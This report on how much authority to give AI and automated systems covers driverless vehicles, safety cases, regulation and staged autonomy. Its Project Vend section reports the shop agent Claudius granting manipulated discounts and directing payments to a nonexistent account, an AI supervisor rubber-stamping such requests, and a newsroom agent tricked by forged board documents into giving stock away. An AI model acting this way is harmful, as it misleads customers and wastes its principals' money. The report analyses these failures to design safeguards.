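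Aurora said its trucks had driven 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 without a collision that its system caused. By the rule of three, such collisions happen less than once every 83,000 miles or so. RAND's test for deaths would take about 1,100 times as many miles. For much of that distance, an observer sat in the driver's seat. Aurora added the observers in May 2025 at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks, and said they did not drive. If so, the miles still count as the software's own, but the record is little evidence of how a truck would handle a breakdown with nobody in it.

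Some rules assume that somebody is in the truck. In the US, the driver of a truck that stops beside a highway must put out warning triangles within ten minutes. In October 2025 the federal regulator gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

A company that runs hundreds of trucks can limit the damage from a new kind of failure by adding routes and weather conditions one at a time, as Aurora did. Such a company can also control its risk when it dispatches trucks. A limit on how many trucks may be on one road in bad weather would cap the loss from a wrong forecast, as a position limit does in financial markets.

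### Ports and ships

Ports automated much earlier because they could close off the work area. A container terminal in Rotterdam has moved containers on driverless vehicles since 1993, in a fenced yard where the vehicles follow markers in the ground. People stay out while the vehicles are running, so a vehicle can nearly always stop safely.

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the computers of the shipping company Maersk and stopped work at 17 of its 76 port terminals. The cranes were undamaged, but staff at the gates no longer knew where each container was, and lorries queued for miles. An AI scheduler with authority over every terminal could cause a similar stoppage by mistake. Terminals that can keep working from a local copy of their records would be less disrupted by either malware or a scheduler's mistake.

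Ships meet more surprises than port vehicles and can't always stop safely, since a ship without power drifts. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, designed to sail without a crew, entered service in 2022 with one aboard. The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one by 2030, to apply from 2032. It intends to base the mandatory code on experience gained in the years between.

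### Supply chains that amplify mistakes

Ordering software can cause trouble over weeks instead of seconds. In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and brewer each order from the next, and goods arrive after a delay. Suppose customers go from buying 100 crates a week to 110, and each company orders enough to meet its latest demand and keep two weeks' worth in stock. The retailer orders 130 crates. The wholesaler sees its demand rise from 100 to 130 and orders 190. The distributor then orders 370, and the brewer brews 910.

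Each company's rule seems reasonable on its own. If companies needed approval to change an order by more than 20 per cent a week, all four would order or brew 120 crates. That limit would also slow their response to a real surge in demand, such as the one for face masks in 2020, so someone has to be available to approve exceptions.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 laboratory study in which groups of AI agents ran the Beer Game, a supply-chain simulation, at lower total cost than human teams. The result is encouraging, but the game has only one product and fixed delays. Dai and colleagues argue that companies should give AI systems more explicit constraints as they give them more autonomy. They would have companies specify, among other things, an agent's *commitment authority* (which decisions it may make binding) and who can override the agent.

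### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic tested an agent with a good deal of such authority in Project Vend. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

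The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Customers talked Claudius into discounts, and it offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke, for less than they cost. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Most of these failures had little to do with knowledge of shopkeeping; customers had learned that Claudius would grant their requests, so they kept making them.

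In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius now had records of what each item had cost and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius, but Seymour Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. An approver built on a similar model to the agent's may accept the same arguments, so its approval is weak evidence that a decision is sound.

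The agent also faced situations nobody had planned for. It was ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone pointed out that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025. Reporters looked for the agent's weaknesses, as traders would in a market, and persuaded it to give its stock away, partly with forged documents from a supposed board of directors. It lost more than $1,000.

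### Spending limits, approval and reversal

The newsroom could lose only the money it had let the agent spend. A fixed budget works like a loss limit, and an approval threshold works like an order-size limit. Suppose a purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a month, 900 of them for $200 or less, and gets 1 per cent of all its orders wrong. If a person approves every order above $200, they review 100 orders a month. About nine of the unreviewed orders will be wrong, and together they will cost at most about $1,800.

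An approval threshold fails if the agent can split orders. It might buy a $2,000 machine as ten $200 parts because that was the cheapest way to get it, with no intention of evading the rule. A limit on total spending per supplier or per week would catch this, just as a position limit catches repeated small trades. Payment companies are beginning to build such limits into payments. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google and its partners announced in September 2025, a shopper can sign a digital mandate stating what an agent may buy and for how much.

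How much authority is reasonable also depends on whether someone can undo the decision. A company can return office chairs but not fresh fish, and a bank can often reverse a card payment but seldom an instant transfer. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash, but they cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 154 stocks, and Knight bore the loss on the rest. If a decision can't be undone, delaying it briefly may work nearly as well. An agent that buys fish could place its order at noon for release at two, giving a person or a second program time to notice that it has ordered 400 kilos instead of 40.

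### The price of demanding reliability

The research organisation METR measures AI models by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks they can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, but 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 3 hours. Someone who requires an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent can therefore delegate tasks at most a fifth as long.

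Most purchasing and trading requires a success rate far above 80 per cent. METR fits a curve in which the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), falls by the same amount each time the task doubles in length. If 16 hours and 3 hours are two points on that curve, it gives rough estimates of the task lengths at which higher success rates are possible.

| Required success rate | Longest task | Basis |
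|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 16 hours | METR's lower bound |
| 80 per cent | 3 hours | METR's estimate |
| 90 per cent | About 70 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99 per cent | About 4 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 99.9 per cent | About 14 seconds | Extrapolated |

The last two rows are not reliable as predictions. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and a model's rare failures on short tasks may have different causes from its common failures on long ones. If the true 50 per cent figure is above 16 hours and the 80 per cent figure is right, the curve is flatter and the 99 per cent figure is even shorter. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with a clear test of success. They don't include customers with forged documents or rivals trading against the model, so its success rate at buying or trading could be quite different.

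A company can often accept a lower success rate if it can check the result. An engineer may gain a lot from a model that succeeds four times in five, because they can test three hours' worth of code in ten minutes and discard it if it fails. If a treasurer let the same model make final payments, one in five would be wrong, and the treasurer would discover the errors only after the money had been sent.

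## What must be shown before autonomy is granted, widened or restored?

Before a system gets more authority, someone has to accept that the evidence about it applies to the new use. Transport regulators increasingly ask companies for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and California's rules of April 2026 and the UN driving rules of June 2026 both require one.

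### A safety case for one claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a log or some other record that establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis on freeways and claims that they enter no more than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter. The company says that road agencies announce 90 per cent of closures in advance, that it routes its cars around those, and that in tests the cars fail to recognise 1 closure in 100. It multiplies the 10 per cent of closures that are unannounced by the 1 per cent that the cars fail to recognise, which gives one in 1,000.

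The claim could be false even if both figures are accurate. The tests covered closures of every kind, but on the road the cars mainly face unannounced ones, such as a lane coned off in a hurry after a pipe bursts. If the cars miss 1 in 20 of those, they enter one closed lane in 200, which is five times the claimed rate. Engineers call a doubt like this a *defeater*. The company can answer it by testing the cars on unannounced closures alone.

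The full case would contain several smaller claims, each with its own doubts:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The cars stay away from announced closures | Agencies' notices, compared with the routes the cars took | A crew starts early, after a car has set off |
| They recognise unannounced closures | Tests on layouts the developers have not seen | All the layouts come from one state, and crews elsewhere space their cones differently |
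| They stay out of a closure they have recognised | Logs of the paths the software planned | The software puts avoiding some other hazard first, as Waymo's did |
| A car that enters by mistake can stop without endangering anyone | Trials on a closed course | The only safe place to stop is where people are working |
| The evidence applies to the current software | A version number on every test | An update to another part of the software has changed the car's behaviour |

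The assessor then has to decide whether each doubt has an adequate answer. If one doesn't, the company can do more work, accept a narrower permission or ask the assessor to openly accept the remaining risk.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

The table lists only doubts that somebody thought of. A safety case can cover unknown hazards only indirectly, through claims about how thoroughly the company searched for hazards, what the car does when it encounters something unfamiliar, and how quickly the company would notice a new hazard and react.

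*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) warns that many of the worst accidents come from components that all work correctly but interact in ways nobody anticipated. Analysts searching for hazards often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. For closed lanes, the system includes the crew that places the cones, the agency that sends the notices and the remote assistant who responds to the car's requests. One method for searching more widely is *System Theoretic Process Analysis*, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. When researchers applied it to software that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, they found hazards in both that nobody had recognised. No search can show that its list of hazards is complete, but the log of surprises gives a partial check. If new types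 of surprise keep appearing, the case has to rely more on the car's response to them.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the response should depend as little as possible on the learned software. They would have simpler components guard that software, as in the Simplex architecture. But a guard that keeps the vehicle out of closed lanes would probably need learned perception of its own to recognise cones, and the company would need evidence that the guard doesn't miss the same cones as the driving software.

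For new technology, they also accept some "learning by doing", in which engineers recover from failures and improve the system, but only where some failures are acceptable. A taxi company could reasonably learn this way about missed exits, but not about people working behind cones.

Lee and colleagues describe another source of unknowns, which arises when a company builds its system on another company's language model. The supplier may change the model without notice, and the safety case then no longer covers the system in use. The company needs either a contract that fixes the model's version or a way to detect changes and retest the system before it acts again.

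### Three gaps

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton et al., 2019) identifies where autonomous systems lack the usual conditions for assurance.

A *semantic gap* exists when nobody can completely specify what the system is supposed to do. For example, the rule "stay out of closed lanes" doesn't cover a police officer waving the car into one to get past a crash. Engineers can add that exception, but then they have to specify how the car should recognise an officer and what it should do if a construction worker makes the same gesture. A car can meet its specification and still do the wrong thing, so testing it against the specification would not reveal the problem.

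Burton and colleagues define a *responsibility gap* as a situation in which the normal conditions for holding a person morally responsible are absent. If a driverless taxi hits a road worker, its engineers did not choose that behaviour, its passenger had no control, and a remote assistant may never have received a request for help. The *liability gap* is the same problem for compensation. The injured worker might have to prove which part of the software was defective and who should have known.

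A legislature can do much to close the last two gaps by deciding in advance who will be responsible for the car and who will pay. More testing would not close them. The first gap would still remain, because somebody has to say what the car should have done.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2013), who led the official review of the accident, explains in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

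The Nimrod had a recent safety case, for which consultants charged more than £3 million according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, but it missed the fire risk. The review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made preparing the case a matter of paperwork.

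The 30-year record was poor support for that assumption. Haddon-Cave's speech in Judiciary of England and Wales' *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference* mentions a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that alarmed nobody. The record therefore contained warnings, and much of it dated from when the aircraft was younger and the RAF used it less heavily than it later did over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

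Critics argue that a company usually writes its safety case when it already wants to launch, so its staff look for evidence that supports launching. Sujan (2016) reports criticism that such practices contributed to accidents, and cites studies suggesting there was little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. This should concern regulators who are now making safety cases a condition for driverless cars.

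The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can be worse than none, because it gives false reassurance. But the accident review concluded that a careful one would have identified the risk and prevented the accident. The remedy is to make someone responsible for trying to refute the case. A regulator could require an outside team, paid the same whatever it finds, to choose some of the tests and publish any doubts the company could not resolve. The regulator could also ask what the company changed because of the safety case. If nothing changed, the company probably wrote the case to support a decision it had already made.

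### The UN driving rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum voted twice, on matching sets of rules, because countries belong to two treaties on vehicle standards.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
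| Support | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties voting | 13 countries, including the US, China and Canada |
| Legal force | From about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object | Established in June 2026, but binding only where a country puts it into its own law |
| Does approval in one country count in others? | Yes | No |

The voting figures come from an AFP report in The Korea Herald, in which a UN official also says entry into force is expected in January 2027. UN News put the wait at "roughly one month", but that cannot be right for Regulation No. 185 because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object.

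Both sets of rules require four main things of a manufacturer:

- **Safety management.** The company needs an audited system for managing safety from development through to use on the road.
- **A safety case.** It must argue, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its stated operational design domain.
- **Credible testing.** It must combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, and show that its simulations are accurate enough for the conclusions it draws from them.
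- **Monitoring in service.** It must watch how its cars perform, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities.

The cars must also carry a data recorder, but neither set of rules gives a maximum crash rate. The text requires that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the text sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a database of vehicle regulations, an official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

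The general standard is that the car must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This is stricter than Waymo's average-driver benchmark and harder to check, because nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A company might compare its car with a mathematical model of a good driver or with a list of good driving behaviours, and the two methods could give different answers for the same car. Some flexibility is sensible, since no single number would suit both an airport shuttle and a motorway truck, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's skill.

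Countries are already considering what the rules leave out. In April 2026 SAE pointed out that the draft did not require a report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition, but stopped in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Under that provision, a taxi that blocked a fire station could count as having stopped successfully. On 2 October the European Commission proposed that companies prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs), which would have been useful during San Francisco's power cut. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, sensibly calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

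The US voted for the technical regulation, but Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the text into its law. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, a requirement that "no unreasonable risk" does not meet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has published its own mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

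### What California's mileage gates can show

California grants permission in three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 miles at each testing step for most vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* reports that low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles and that no other US state requires a set number of test miles for a permit.

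The table shows what those distances would prove if nothing went wrong. The third column uses the rule of three. The last uses the rate for human drivers from Kalra and Paddock's study, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Vehicle | Miles at each step | Highest failure rate consistent with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence | Chance that a vehicle ten times as crash-prone as a human has no reported crash |
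|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed | 10,000 | One in 3,300 miles | 83% |
| Most others | 50,000 | One in 17,000 miles | 39% |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | One in 167,000 miles | Less than 0.01% |

A 50,000-mile test can screen out bad applicants. A car that failed every 5,000 miles on average would have less than one chance in 20,000 of completing it without a failure. But the test provides almost no evidence about rare harm. A car that killed people 100 times as often as human drivers do would still have a 95 per cent chance of completing it without a death. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, covered 50,000 miles about every two hours.

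The test-mileage requirement for trucks is much better at exposing a dangerous vehicle, but the DMV could not reasonably require a crash-free record. A truck that crashed as often as the average driver would have a 61 per cent chance of at least one reported crash in 500,000 miles. The DMV therefore has to examine what happened during the test miles as well as count them. Its new reporting rules should help, since they cover system failures, stalled vehicles and hard braking. Miles from the first step, with a safety driver aboard, are weaker evidence than those from the second.

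Applicants must also describe their safety case, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. For widening and withdrawing autonomy, the most useful change may be the power to restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. A regulator that can only suspend a company must choose between tolerating a fault and stopping the whole service. The November 2026 order instead kept Waymo's driverless cars off freeways and let them continue on city streets. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

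Congress may override some of this. According to Sidley, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would bar states from restricting the introduction of automated driving systems into interstate commerce once the manufacturer had developed a safety case. After Nimrod, a safety case that nobody outside the company has to accept is a weak basis for removing other checks.

### Britain's law and the rules for aircraft

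The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims for the principles officials will use to judge driverless cars. The cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain must be safer with them than without them. A car could meet the first aim and fail the second, for example if it drove carefully but often stopped where other drivers would crash into it.

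The Act also does much to close the gaps in responsibility. A company must be responsible for how each authorised car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences. A car with nobody in charge inside needs a licensed operator. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay people injured by a self-driving car, so they don't have to find the defect themselves, and then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. Ministers can suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government has said it aims to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

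Aviation regulators have moved more slowly, partly because their methods don't work well for learned software. Testing can't demonstrate the failure rates required of the most critical aircraft functions, so engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and check that the code does nothing else. They can't do this with a neural network, because it has no line of code for a requirement such as "recognise the runway".

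The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works in a team with a person, and Level 3 AI decides and acts with little or no human supervision. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and only for software that stops learning before it enters service. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and document how the training produced the result. In November 2025 the agency proposed turning this approach into formal specifications, again for Levels 1 and 2.

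The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Engineers can assess learned AI before release, but they would have to keep assessing learning AI as it changes in flight. The FAA plans to begin with uses where failure would do little harm and apply the lessons to more critical ones.

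Aviation and road-vehicle regulators both ask for an argument supported by several types of evidence. Where that evidence is incomplete, EASA has provided no route to approval for AI with the highest level of authority, while the UN rules let a car take full control of driving if its manufacturer can persuade an assessor and monitors the car afterwards. This difference is easier to defend than it looks, because a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop.

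### Granting authority in stages

None of these rules specifies in detail how a company should move from one set of conditions to the next. A regulator could add a five-step rule for this. The example used here is freeway driving, with a target that vehicles enter no more than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter.

1. **Add one condition at a time.** If the company adds night driving and rain together and entries increase, it can't easily tell which is to blame. Even a single addition brings in many combinations. If four conditions that may each be present or absent are already allowed, a fifth creates 16 new combinations, and the tests should sample all of them.
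2. **Test on withheld situations.** An outside body chooses closure layouts that the developers have never seen. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 layouts without an entry, or about 4,740 if the rule allows one. Road agencies' records and other fleets' logs could supply many of them, for use in simulation.
3. **Set the exposure and the failure limit in advance.** The regulator decides how many cars may use the new condition, for how long, and how many failures will end the trial.
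4. **Restrict quickly.** When the cars reach the limit, they lose the new condition that day, before anyone has established the cause.
5. **Restore slowly.** The company explains the cause, passes a fresh set of withheld tests and returns with fewer cars.

The failure limit in step 3 is a compromise between two mistakes. The table assumes a trial in which the cars encounter 500 closures.

| The regulator restricts after | Chance of restricting cars that enter 1 in 1,000 | Chance of restricting cars that enter 1 in 100 |
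|---|---|---|
| One entry | 39% | 99% |
| Two entries | 9% | 96% |
| Three entries | 1% | 88% |

If entering a closure could kill a road worker, it seems right to restrict autonomy after the first entry, even though this would interrupt 39 per cent of trials with acceptable cars. For a failure that only delays traffic, restricting after two or three would be more reasonable. These figures assume that closures are independent. If seven cars fail at one badly marked site, the regulator should count a single failure when estimating a rate, but the company should close that site to its fleet after the first car.

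Autonomy should be restricted faster than it is restored, because one failure provides far more information than one success. A car that enters 1 road closure in 100 is ten times as likely to enter the next one as a car that enters 1 in 1,000. The two cars are almost equally likely to avoid it (99 per cent against 99.9), so it takes about 254 avoided closures to cancel the evidence of one entry. A company that restores its service after a week without an entry may have seen only twenty avoided closures.

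### Testing until the car passes

A test with a 5 per cent chance of approving an unacceptable car offers that level of protection only if the company takes the test once. Suppose ten successive software versions all fall short of the target, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The company will present the version that passed as the one that fixed the problem, and its engineers may believe it.

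Checking a single test repeatedly as it continues has a similar but smaller effect. Suppose the company plans to drive far enough to pass with no failures. If a failure occurs, it extends the test to the distance at which one failure is allowed, then to the distance for two, and so on. A car that fails at exactly the unacceptable rate has about an 8 per cent chance of passing if the company allows up to one extension, 9 per cent with up to two and 13 per cent with up to five. If the company can keep extending the test indefinitely, the car will eventually pass.

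A regulator can allow retests and still keep the total chance of a false approval below 5 per cent by making each attempt harder to pass than the last. For example, the chance of approving an unacceptable car could be limited to 2.5 per cent at the first attempt, 1.25 per cent at the second and 0.625 per cent at the third. To show fewer than one entry per 1,000 layouts, the company would then need about 3,700 layouts without an entry at the first attempt, 4,400 at the second and 5,100 at the third. The company must register every attempt before it begins, including any it later abandons, so that outsiders can tell which attempt it is on.

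### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Everything above depends on the company telling the regulator what happened. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 partly because the DMV decided that Cruise had not done so.

Cruise had been gaining authority quickly. In August 2023 another state agency allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request. On 2 October a human driver struck a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

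The first collision might have been hard for any driver to avoid. But Cruise's software then misjudged where the car had hit the woman, and the car dragged her 20 feet while carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. For anyone assessing the car, this failure of the fallback was the most important part of the event.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed its officials ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played them the whole video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. They concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show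 what happened, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. They did not find that staff had set out to deceive the officials. In 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Whatever the motive, the omission reduced the value of every other report from the company. If a company reports a fraction r of its failures, n miles without a reported failure show that its true failure rate is below about 3/(rn). At r = 1 this is the rule of three. If the company reports half its failures, the limit doubles. If the regulator has no idea what r is, no number of miles gives a limit. Cruise had driven millions of miles without a driver, but after October 2023 the DMV had reason to doubt that the company's account of those miles was complete.

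A regulator can therefore reasonably treat a concealed failure as more serious than the same failure reported promptly. The UK's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information about a driverless car or to give false safety information, and the offence is more serious in some cases where someone dies or is badly hurt. California now lets police officers file a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must report it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority. The DMV can then compare the officers' notices with the company's reports and estimate r for itself.

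## How safe is safe enough, and who bears the risk while evidence is gathered?

A regulator that receives every failure report still has to decide how much harm to accept. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that developers can reduce the risk from a car in open traffic but never eliminate it, so a rule that aims for absolute safety could keep driverless cars off the road altogether. Regulators and researchers have proposed several standards that allow some risk.

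### Four standards

A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing an automated car is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. Engineers call this *positive risk balance*. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, describes a car that only matches the average human driver as "somewhere between drunk and sober". *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that the benchmark should account for whom the car endangers as well as where it drives.

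Under the UN rules and British law, automated vehicles should perform as well as a careful and competent driver. Goodall roughly estimated the crash rate of such drivers from a study that filmed more than 3,500 Americans at the wheel. Drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious in about 19 per cent of the driving sampled but in only 12 per cent of the crashes, so drivers in that state crash about a third less often than average. Nearly all of the reduction comes from paying attention. However, most of the crashes were minor, and drunk drivers cause a much larger share of deaths than of minor crashes.

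More generally, British safety law requires risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds upper limits on a person's yearly risk of death, about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public.

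The remaining standard is that no group of road users should be worse off, even if total harm falls. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission recommended it. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) also argues for it, and lists road workers, children and cyclists among the groups to protect.

### One fleet judged four ways

Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people a year in a city of one million, including 10 of its 5,000 road workers. A driverless fleet then replaces all the human drivers and injures 500 people a year, including 20 road workers.

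| Standard | Does it accept the fleet? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average human | Yes | 500 injuries instead of 1,000 |
| Careful and competent human | In total, but not near roadworks | By Goodall's estimate, careful drivers would injure about 670 people, but only 7 road workers |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Depends on what a remedy costs | The company must adopt any remedy whose cost is not grossly out of proportion |
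| No group worse off | No | Injuries to road workers double |

Suppose the cars could avoid roadworks by taking longer routes, which would prevent 15 of the 20 injuries to workers. If each injury does $100,000 of harm, the detours would prevent $1.5 million of harm a year. Under ALARP, the company must make the detours if they cost $500,000, but could probably refuse if they cost $50 million.

It would still have to respect the upper limit. If 1 injury in 20 is fatal, the unmodified fleet kills one road worker a year, which gives each worker a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of death. That is within the limit for workers but above the limit for the public. Either limit could apply to road workers, because they accept some danger from their own job but don't work for the taxi company.

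With the detours, the fleet injures 485 people, five of them road workers, and passes all four tests. Regulators should therefore look for a restriction like this before choosing between the standards. If none existed, a strict rule against making any group worse off would be hard to defend, because it would prevent 10 injuries to road workers but lead to 510 more among other people.

That rule also needs a fixed list of groups. Suppose a regulator divides the public into 50 groups, each with two injuries a year under human drivers. A fleet that halved the risk for every group would still have a 62 per cent chance of appearing to double it in at least one, because each group has so few injuries.

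In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman would require a car to meet each of several minimum standards, so that a good result on one can't make up for failing another. He imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone they kill is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject such cars. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that rejecting them would be better, since it would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. His example is more persuasive as a reason to fix the fault before expanding the fleet.

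### The case for deploying early

In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing driverless cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. At its simplest, their calculation for each year is

deaths = miles × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

where s is the share of miles that driverless cars drive, h is the death rate per mile with human drivers and a is the rate with driverless cars. They varied these quantities over time to produce 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

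| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10 per cent better than humans | Nearly perfect |
| About 90 per cent better by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Share of miles reaches 80 per cent | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

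A 10 per cent safety advantage saves few lives while self-driving cars are rare. In a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10 per cent safer and drive 1 per cent of the miles save 37 lives a year. Cars that are 90 per cent safer and drive 80 per cent of the miles save about 26,600. Cars that are 10 per cent more dangerous would likewise cause only 37 extra deaths a year while they drive 1 per cent of the miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that releasing cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall, if early use made them improve quickly.

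### Is the car already safer?

Kalra herself said there was no accepted way to tell, before wide use, whether a car had reached a given level of safety. By the method in her earlier work with Paddock, showing that a car causes 10 per cent fewer deaths would take about 50 billion miles of driving. Partly for this reason, an official of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road-safety offices, called the 2017 analysis "deeply speculative" (Medical Xpress, 2017).

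Even when an automated car is safer than the average car, the automation may not be the reason. Koopman and Widen describe an automated car that is safer than average only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car might be safer still with a person driving. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which the estimated crash rate was 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off.

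Waymo's injury record now supports this premise for its own cars on the streets where they have driven, but it can't support the premise for a competitor's cars or for Waymo's cars on freeways.

### Does it improve with use?

Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve or be adopted; users supply those figures. If the cars in the early scenario stayed 10 per cent safer and never improved, they would save only about an eighth as many lives as they would if they kept improving. Waiting would save far more lives than that if developers could perfect the cars without deploying them early.

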